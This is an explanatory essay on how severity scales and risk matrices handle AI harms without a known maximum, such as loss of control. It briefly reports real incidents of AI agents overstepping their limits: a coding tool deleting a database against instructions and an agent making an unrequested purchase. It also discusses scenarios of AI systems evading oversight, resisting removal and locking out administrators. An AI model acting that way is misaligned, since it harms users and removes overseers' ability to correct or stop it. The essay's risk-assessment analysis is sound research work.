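# Severity Scales and AI Harms Without a Known Maximum

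## Severity, likelihood and harms without a known maximum

Governments, engineers and insurers compare dangers by how likely each one is and how bad it would be. A severity scale rates how bad a harm is, using either ordered levels or a numerical measure. Many severity scales stop at a top level, often labelled "catastrophic", which covers every harm above its lower limit. Some laws and policies set only a harm floor, the smallest loss they count as catastrophic. Both approaches work well enough for floods and power cuts, where people have a fair idea of how bad the worst event could get.

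Severity scales are harder to apply to advanced AI. Some of the outcomes that researchers and regulators worry about, such as people permanently losing control of powerful AI systems, are unbounded harms, meaning that nobody knows or agrees on a maximum for them, whether or not a physical maximum exists. A scale can still place such harms in its top level, but it is then hard to compare two harms within that level or work out how much it is worth paying to make one of them less likely.

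### Risk as a list of scenarios

A common starting point is more than forty years old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Their analyst writes one row for each scenario $s_i$, with its probability $p_i$ and a measure $x_i$ of the damage. The risk is the whole set of rows:

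$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Likelihood is $p_i$, and severity is the size of $x_i$. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to AI, combining the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse with the severity of their outcomes.

A single number is often handier than a table. Expected harm is the average loss, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Its units depend on the inputs. In an example from TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, damage in euros and probability per year give an expected harm in euros per year.

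Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as probability times consequence. They preferred "probability and consequence" because the product makes very different situations look the same. A factory that kills one person every year and a factory with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people both have an expected harm of one death a year. Few people would treat the two factories alike, and an emergency planner shouldn't.

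Kaplan and Garrick proposed a curve instead of the average. They ordered the scenarios by damage and, for each size of loss, added up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve slopes down to the right, and on logarithmic axes it bends towards two limits, which they read as the "probability of any damage at all" and the "maximum possible damage". The maximum for a reactor accident is hard to estimate, but it makes sense to ask for one because only so many people live downwind, whereas nobody knows where to draw that limit for an unbounded harm.

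Critics of such lists can always object that nobody has thought of the worst scenario. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a final row, "other", and asking what probability it deserves given that nothing in it has happened yet. They treated probability as a degree of belief, so they could assign one even to a one-off event with no track record. This is a reasonable way to handle the probability, $p$, but the row also needs a severity, $x$, and the fact that something has never happened is a poor guide to how bad it would be.

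### How a risk matrix combines likelihood and severity

Many organisations skip the full list of numbers and use a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, describes this as a table that maps a frequency rating and a severity rating to a priority level. The UK government keeps one for the whole country, the National Risk Register, which covers dangers from flooding to cyber attacks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), from the UK government, sets out its two scales:

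| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | less than 0.2% | Minor |

Likelihood covers the next five years, or the next two for malicious acts such as terrorism. The impact level depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, assuming that up to half the population develops symptoms.

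Each entry is a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors have excluded "highly unlikely extremes". Excluding them is sensible for an official deciding how many water tankers to keep ready, but it removes the most damaging outcomes before anyone picks a severity level.

### Levels that rank and quantities that add

The grid's two axes look alike but are different kinds of measurement. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that an earlier edition of the register, with the same likelihood bands, defined likelihood by ranges of probability, each about five times the one below, but measured impact on an ordinal scale. An ordinal scale only ranks things. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, or whether the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 4 to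 5. A cardinal quantity, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, has equal units, so people can add it up, average it and call one amount twice another.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, explained the difference in terms of which statistics stay valid when the labels change. On an ordinal scale (his example is the hardness of minerals), any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. Relabelling keeps the median item in the middle but can change which item is at the mean, so strictly speaking nobody should compute a mean from ordinal levels. Stevens accepted the practice because it often led to useful results, but he warned that the error grows as the steps become more unequal.

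The steps on a severity scale can be very unequal. Suppose hazard A always causes a level 4 harm, and hazard B is equally likely to cause a level 1 or a level 5 harm. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, A averages 4 and B averages 3, so A looks worse. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 as an alternative numbering for five such levels. With these numbers, the same hazards average 8 for A and 8.5 for B, so B looks worse.

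Krisper also repeats a case from Cox and colleagues in which one site leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small leak would arguably get a medium score and the large one a high score, yet the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Cox calls a related fault "range compression", where a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different size.

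### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Sometimes "unbounded" describes the scale. The register's "Catastrophic" level has a lower limit but no upper one. The top likelihood band, "more than 25%", ends at 100%, so two risks in that band differ at most fourfold, while two risks in the top impact level can differ by any factor. A harm floor also sets no upper limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the floor in California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, which is more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. For harms measured in numbers, this is a fairly shallow problem, because someone can always add more levels.

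In a mathematical model, the average loss can be infinite even though every possible loss is finite. This happens when the probabilities of larger losses shrink too slowly. For example, if losses come in sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each size is half as likely as the one before, then every size adds the same amount to the average loss, and the sum grows without limit. Any ceiling on losses, however high, makes the average finite.

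The remaining sense concerns value and is the most awkward for AI. Two people can agree on every fact about an outcome and still disagree about whether its badness has a maximum, or what that maximum is.

Deaths show how these senses differ. A scale for deaths among living people can have an open-ended top level, but the number of deaths cannot exceed the world's population, a little over eight billion, so the expected number is also finite. That cap no longer applies if the count includes people who would have lived later. In the survey *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) observes that most of the value an early human extinction would destroy lies in the future it would prevent. That future would eventually end anyway, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so there may well be a physical maximum, but there is no agreed figure for it.

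The disagreement is also about ethics. If the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is enormously bad. Under "person-affecting" theories, what matters is whether an outcome is worse for anyone in particular, so it is less clear how to count people who never come to exist. People who give very high priority to reducing suffering may not think extinction is bad at all, and some writers hold that it would be a net good because of what humans do to other species.

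Greaves counts other outcomes as similarly bad, and some have little to do with deaths, such as an oppressive regime using advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. The harm would be how badly most future people live, which a death count would not measure.

One definition Greaves considers is based on the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. This gives the scale a maximum of 100% even though the total value is unknown, which helps in comparing one such disaster with another. But comparing either disaster with a flood still requires an estimate of the future's total value.

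### Why loss of control is the hardest case

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions that are close to this but differ slightly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks, also requires "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that people might regain control under the EU definition but may never do so under the other. They also distinguish degrees of loss,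 from a deviation that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system behaves in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

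If control never comes back, the harm goes on for as long as the situation lasts, so an assessor filling in the severity column would have to score a harm whose duration nobody can know at the start. Greaves makes this point about the totalitarian takeover, noting that an observer shortly afterwards could not be certain that it was permanent. An assessor scoring the scenario in advance knows even less than that observer would.

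A large and lasting loss of control over AI has no precedent, so there is also no record to work from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and by that definition people can lose some control to AI far below superhuman level. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, note that the lack of historical analogues for a larger loss makes the possible scenarios especially hard to map. They argue that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but nobody can yet do that for general-purpose AI.

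Most of the existing evidence comes from artificial test settings. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase grades the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The judgement is also based on systems available up to mid-2025, so it may well lag behind what the models of late 2026 can do. This evidence helps an assessor a little in estimating $p$ and hardly at all in estimating $x$.

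Severity scales usually measure harm in deaths or money, but a loss of control might at first cause neither deaths nor financial losses. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an account in which human influence over society wears away through drift and dependency, with no single event that anyone could date or score. To plot scenarios from the literature on a graph, Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for severity and left out human disempowerment, which they considered too uncertain.

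The UK register has a similar gap. Its five impact levels apply to acute risks, meaning discrete events that call for an emergency response. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. In reply to a February 2026 parliamentary question about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the next edition, the minister Dan Jarvis said that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

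### From describing a risk to deciding about it

Regulators and AI companies also have to act on their assessments, and they often use thresholds to do so. A risk threshold is the highest probability, severity or combination of the two that people are prepared to accept. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

A practical advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can test for them without quantifying the worst case. Jackson and colleagues object that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks, so a test result gives neither the probability nor the size of a harm. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement closer to nuclear or aviation practice, in which developers model the risk and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. But that comparison requires an estimate of severity.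 If severity is recorded as a level, every harm in the top level counts the same. If it is recorded as a number, someone has to choose one for a harm with no agreed maximum, and the expected harm may then depend almost entirely on that choice. This leaves open what a risk framework should record, and what people should base their decisions on, when the worst case has no known maximum.

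## What severity scales lose above their top level

A severity scale treats every harm in its top level alike, so it loses more information the more those harms differ. The data published from a recent survey of AI experts are enough to check how much they differ.

### The MIT Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the other participants' answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the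 number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with psychologists at the University of Queensland, put the same question for each risk: how likely is each level of harm between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards? Each expert spread 100 points over five levels. They then did it again on the assumption that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The definitions of the levels covered ten kinds of harm, of which these are three:

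| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
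| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached.

The researchers then calculated an expected severity for each risk. If $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$, the formula is

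$$E = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5, which has an expected severity of 2.55. The five highest scores, without new safeguards, were:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of level 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
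| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

These numbers are alarming, but the threshold for "catastrophic" is lower than the word suggests, because financial losses alone can meet it. One anonymous expert thought that, even with safeguards, it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion in five years, so on one reading of the scale, biased hiring and lending could reach level 5 with far fewer than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused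 on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

Combining the 18 risks into one figure would also be a mistake. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the experts were never asked for a joint probability, and the catastrophes probably overlap, since the same event could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics.

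### Two million deaths and eight billion

A disaster that kills two million people and one that kills all eight billion both get a 5 on this scale, even though the second kills 4,000 times as many people. A safeguard that turned the larger disaster into the smaller one would not change the score.

This makes the headline result hard to compare with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that produced much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. In one case, the threshold for catastrophe was around 800 million deaths. Part of the gap must come from the higher threshold, and part may come from who made the forecasts, since AI specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Nobody can separate these two causes using the Delphi data, because each expert gave a single probability for everything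 above the study's top threshold.

The non-monetary definitions have a similar problem. The top level includes both a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Saeri and colleagues suggest that global lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths, but the scale has no higher level for it.

Averaging the levels causes the kind of error that Stevens warned about. Suppose risk A has a 90% chance of level 1 and a 10% chance of level 5, while risk B has a 60% chance of level 1 and a 40% chance of level 2. Then

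$$E_A = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$$

$$E_B = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$$

Risks A and B have identical scores. But if the harm is physical, risk A has a one-in-ten chance of killing more than a million people, which is over 100,000 expected deaths, while risk B injures some people and kills nobody.

The formula counts a move from level 1 to level 5 as four times a move from level 1 to level 2, so a one-point cut in the chance of catastrophe counts the same as a four-point cut in the chance of minor harm. Probably no one would defend that weighting if they saw it written down.

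A milder version appears in the real results. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 in expected severity, but the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 12.8% for the second. Similarly, safeguards lowered expected severity by about half a level at most, but they cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities almost in half, to 12%.

Saeri and colleagues published the probabilities as well as the averages, so readers can look directly at the chance of level 5. Readers cannot separate the chance of two million deaths from the chance of eight billion, because the survey didn't collect that information. Respondents would have had to estimate the chance of exceeding each of several death tolls, which is what an exceedance curve shows.

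The team tested the survey on six experts, who found the original $10 billion threshold for catastrophic losses too low, partly because some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion. This left a gap in the scale, because a $50 billion loss is too big for level 4 and too small for level 5. They considered adding a sixth level to fill the gap but decided that the added precision didn't justify the extra effort for participants. That was probably reasonable, since the survey already covered 24 risks, two scenarios and many other questions. A level between 4 and 5 would also not have distinguished between losses above $100 billion.

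### What Cox proved about risk matrices

The Delphi study kept its probabilities, whereas a risk matrix puts both severity and likelihood into bands. Cox, who named range compression, also worked out how badly it affects comparisons between hazards. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, in some cases less than 10%.

A matrix can also get the order wrong. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each at 0.5. Two low values give a "low" rating, one high value gives "medium" and two high values give "high". Now take two hazards:

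| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
| D | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

Hazard C has the larger expected harm but the lower rating. Cox considered the case where every hazard, like these two, has a probability and severity that add up to 0.75. Every hazard rated medium then has a smaller expected harm than every hazard rated low, so a manager who follows the matrix would do worse than one who tosses a coin. He called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. This exact relationship is artificial, but large disasters do tend to be rarer than small ones.

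Another of Cox's results matters more for unbounded harms. He required a weak kind of consistency, in which every hazard rated highest has a larger expected harm than every hazard rated lowest. He showed that no cell in the lowest likelihood band can then have the highest rating, because every cell in that band contains hazards with probabilities close to zero, and so with almost no expected harm.

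His argument assumes that severity has an upper limit. If the top severity level has none, the corner cell for very unlikely and catastrophic hazards contains some with negligible expected harm and others with arbitrarily large expected harm, so no single rating suits it. Many people would put an AI takeover in that cell.

People usually defend coarse levels by pointing to poor data. Poor data seem to justify wide bands, but they give no reason to leave the top band without an upper limit. If nobody can tell whether the chance of an event is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 8,000, it is more honest to say "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000" than to pick a number. Cox himself recommended using matrices cautiously, not banning them.

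### A scale that reaches 500 million deaths

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) relies on this defence and extends the scale much further. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, in which engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. For AI, the paper recommends "coarse-grained bands", on the grounds that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. Assessors break a scenario into steps, write down the evidence and assumptions for each, and choose a band for likelihood and another for severity.

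The likelihood bands are true orders of magnitude, with each covering a tenfold range, from 1 in 100 million up to certainty. (There is also a zero level for things that are impossible or nearly so.) The severity bands get wider as they go up:

| Level | Deaths, from | Damage, from | An example given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
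| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The $40 billion at level 4 looks like a misprint for $400 billion, since levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million of damage.

Wisakanto and colleagues made each band wider than the one below it because they expect the effects of AI to cascade through society, so that a local incident can turn into a global one. They set the thresholds by multiplying successive terms of the Fibonacci sequence, starting with 21, and rounding the results. Before rounding, level 2 begins at 21 deaths, level 3 at 21 × 34 = 714, and level 4 at 714 × 55 = 39,270. A seventh level would multiply the level 6 threshold by 233 and begin at around 117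 billion deaths. That is far more than the number of people alive, so the scale stops at level 6 for deaths among living people.

This scale separates very large harms better than the Delphi scale does. It puts two million deaths in level 4 and eight billion in level 6. Its top level still runs from 500 million deaths to eight billion, but that is a factor of 16, compared with several thousand on the Delphi scale.

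Estimates of financial damage reach the limit of the world's money before estimates of deaths reach the limit of its population. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would correspond to $5,000 trillion, but level 6 begins at $400 trillion, or $800,000 per death. The two columns therefore disagree at the level that contains the worst cases. Level 6 also includes harms that neither column measures, such as an AI system that manages to "robustly disempower humanity", and the table doesn't show whether that is better or worse than a nuclear war.

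Assessors lose some of the gain when they combine severity with likelihood. A table converts each pair of levels into an overall risk level from 0 to 9. A 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths and near-certain extinction both get a 9. The expected deaths are 350,000 in the first case and about eight billion in the second, more than 20,000 times as many.

The misranking that Cox described can occur here too. A 10% chance of 40,000 deaths has an overall risk level of 8, with 4,000 expected deaths. A 1-in-20,000 chance of eight billion deaths has a level of 7, with 400,000 expected deaths. Someone working down the list would first address the risk that has fewer expected deaths. The framework logs every scenario and the reasoning behind it, so a careful reader could catch this, but a reader who sees only the summary could not.

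### Nuclear accidents, hurricanes and earthquakes

Other fields have run into the tops of their scales, and they responded in different ways.

Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency helped to create in 1990. It has seven levels of incidents and accidents, each meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Level 7 begins at a release equivalent to several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). In April 2011 Japan's authorities raised the Fukushima accident to level 7, the same as Chernobyl. They estimated that Fukushima had released 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels, compared with about 5.2 million for Chernobyl. Tenfold steps would put the two accidents about one level apart, but the scale stops at level 7.

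The geophysicist David Smythe responded with a proposal later that year, in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale for quantification of severe and catastrophic events* (2011). He objected that the official scale had no definition beyond level 7, that it was essentially a tool for public communication, and that it mixed up the size of an accident with its effects. His alternative is a formula with no top:

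$$M = \log_{10}(20R)$$

Here $R$ is the amount of radioactivity that escapes into the air beyond the site, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 keeps the results close to the familiar levels. Chernobyl comes out at 8.0 and, on the higher of the two Japanese estimates, Fukushima at 7.1. An accident that released ten times as much as Chernobyl would be a 9.0, without anyone having to agree on a new level.

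Hurricane forecasters have so far kept Category 5 as the top level of the Saffir–Simpson scale, which rates storms by wind speed. Category 5 covers winds of 157 miles per hour or more. Michael Wehner and James Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale in a warming world*, explored a Category 6 starting at 192 miles per hour and found that five storms since 2013 would have qualified. One argument against the change is that winds at the bottom of Category 5 already destroy most ordinary houses, so residents would learn little they could use from a higher category. Another is that water kills more people in hurricanes than wind does, so a finer wind scale would draw attention to the wrong danger.

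The argument about houses works well for hurricanes. A top level loses little information that matters if everything in it calls for the same response, and "leave now" is the right advice at both 160 and 200 miles per hour. The argument works much less well for AI. The world could recover from two million deaths, terrible as that would be, but not from extinction, so it is reasonable to spend far more on preventing extinction. Category 6 would have no upper limit either, so adding it would only move the problem from 157 to 192 miles per hour.

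Charles Richter's 1935 magnitude scale was logarithmic and had no top level, but it still failed to distinguish between the largest earthquakes. It used the height of the waves recorded by a particular kind of seismograph, which responds to fairly rapid shaking. A very large fault takes minutes to break and puts most of its extra energy into slower waves, so beyond a certain size the reading barely grows. Seismologists call this saturation. A later scale used slower surface waves, with a period of about 20 seconds, but it also saturated, at a magnitude a little above 8. It gave the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the Chilean earthquake of 1960 nearly the same magnitude, around 8.3.

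The solution was to measure something else. Thomas Hanks and Hiroo Kanamori (1979), in *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, based magnitude on the seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of the fault that slipped and the average distance it moved:

$$M_0 = \mu A D, \qquad M_w = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\log_{10} M_0 - 9.1\right)$$

with $M_0$ in newton metres. This doesn't saturate, because a bigger rupture always has a bigger area or a longer slip. San Francisco is now at about 7.9 and Chile at 9.5, which means that the Chilean earthquake had roughly 250 times the seismic moment.

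The earthquake case shows that removing a scale's top level may not be enough, because the quantity the scale measures can have its own maximum. Deaths among living people cannot exceed about eight billion, and financial losses cannot exceed roughly the value of everything people own, but the harm from a permanent loss of control might keep growing after both had reached their limits.

### Why loss of control has no magnitude

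A logarithmic measure works by comparing an amount $x$ with a reference amount $x_0$:

$$M = \log_{10}\frac{x}{x_0}$$

Each extra point then means ten times as much of $x$, which only makes sense if $x$ is a cardinal quantity with a true zero. Radioactivity, wind speed and seismic moment all qualify, and people can measure them, or at least estimate them from instruments, without first agreeing on how bad the event was.

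Deaths qualify too, and a logarithmic scale of deaths would be easy to make. Two million deaths would score 6.3 and eight billion would score 9.9. This would fix the first of the Delphi scale's two problems for harms that consist mainly of deaths.

A logarithmic scale would still give misleading averages. Suppose a risk is equally likely to kill 100 people or 100 million. The magnitudes, in powers of ten, are 2 and 8. Their average is 5, which corresponds to 100,000 deaths, but the actual average is about 50 million. Anyone who wants the expected harm has to convert magnitudes back into deaths before averaging, and then the largest numbers dominate the answer again.

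Loss of control has no obvious $x$. One could count the AI systems that no longer respond to instructions, the people who depend on them, the share of important decisions that humans no longer make, or the years before anyone regains control. All seem relevant, but nobody has shown how to combine them. A thousand uncontrolled chatbots may matter less than one uncontrolled system in a missile network. The number of years has no known value if control never returns. If a population loses control of its future while everyone stays alive and reasonably well off, a scale based on deaths would need the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

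The size of an event is also different from the harm it does. Seismologists measure the energy of an earthquake separately from the shaking in a particular town, and a magnitude 8 under an empty desert may hurt nobody. Smythe's formula likewise measures how much radioactivity escaped, not how many people it reached. So even if someone found a good physical measure of an AI system running out of control, it would describe the cause, and the severity would still have to be worked out separately.

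### Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control

An alternative is to stop looking for a bigger number and give the worst case a category of its own, defined by what kind of event it is. The Apollo Research study by Stix and colleagues does this for loss of control. It describes three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily |
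| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | No |

The degrees depend on two criteria, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from acting further and stopping any process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to catching a row of dominoes while they are still falling, rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

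They arrived at the three degrees by reading 130 works from academics, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a harmful outcome, and kept the 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost, either from published figures for similar events or from their own rough calculations. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others were two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, and one case each of war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and human manipulation.

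Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 on a chart with severity on one axis and persistence on the other, both running from 0 to 100. The axes are logarithmic, with 0 at $1 and 100 at $550 trillion:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, a score of 62. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The $1.4 billion figure is that threshold adjusted for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and several other hazards, so the line could easily have been lower. A lower line would not have changed the results, because the cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion. Eight scenarios count as bounded, and the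 four extinction scenarios count as strict.

Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate a separate cost for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate on both axes of the chart. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the chart cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but impossible to stop. They argue that longer disasters generally cost more, citing evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises. That is plausible for those events, but less convincing for a loss of control in which the economy keeps working and people no longer run it.

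Stix and colleagues also chose the chart's upper boundary of $550 trillion. They found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe in the literature and describe the boundary as illustrative. It caps the scale, much as $400 trillion does in the table by Wisakanto and colleagues, so the chart is not evidence that extinction is only 18,000 times as bad as a $30 billion accident.

The categories are easier to defend than the chart because the definition of strict loss of control doesn't depend on the $550 trillion figure. An assessor only has to decide whether people could ever contain the harm. The category is also useful to governments in a way that a bigger number would not be. A strict loss of control would affect every country even if it began in one, so governments have a reason to care about each other's precautions that they may not have for a local accident.

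As a result, the middle category, bounded loss of control, runs from $1.4 billion to just under $550 trillion, an almost 400,000-fold range. A bad cyber incident can therefore have the same label as a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide the category further.

Several kinds of case are hard to place:

- Some recent incidents fit the wording of an official definition but seem too small. An AI coding tool deleted a company's database after people had told it not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice arguably covers both. Stix and colleagues class them as deviations and argue that the Code was never meant to reach so far down.
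- In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline. There was no clear path to regaining control when it started, but there turned out to be one, so the scenario is bounded.
- An event can move from one degree to another. A deviation that looks contained may be an early sign of something larger, and an engineered pandemic may or may not end in extinction.
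- A future in which people survive but permanently lose control is awkward. Stix and colleagues draw the upper line where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense", which would make it strict. But they also describe strict events as maximally severe, and all four of their examples are extinctions.

The last of these is the most serious, since permanent disempowerment is what "loss of control" brings to mind. If permanent disempowerment counts as strict, the strict category has the same problem as any other top level, because it groups a tolerable life under permanent AI rule with the death of everyone. If it doesn't, it has to count as bounded, even though nobody can ever end it.

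Timing makes these judgements harder. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may not be able to tell when they lost control, and the damage may come much later. An assessor choosing early between bounded and strict loss of control is like Greaves's observer of a totalitarian takeover, who cannot be certain that it is permanent. Two assessors could therefore agree about everything that has happened so far and still choose different categories.

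## How AI laws and company policies define catastrophic harm

Lawmakers and AI companies mostly avoid such judgements. They set a minimum level of harm, treat every risk above it as catastrophic, and choose safeguards according to what an AI model can do. The minimum ranges from about 50 deaths to harm on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, but hardly any of the rules distinguish between the harms above it.

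### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a large loss. The loss has to be either property damage of more than $1 billion or "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". It also has to come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

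- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody exceeds the threshold. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

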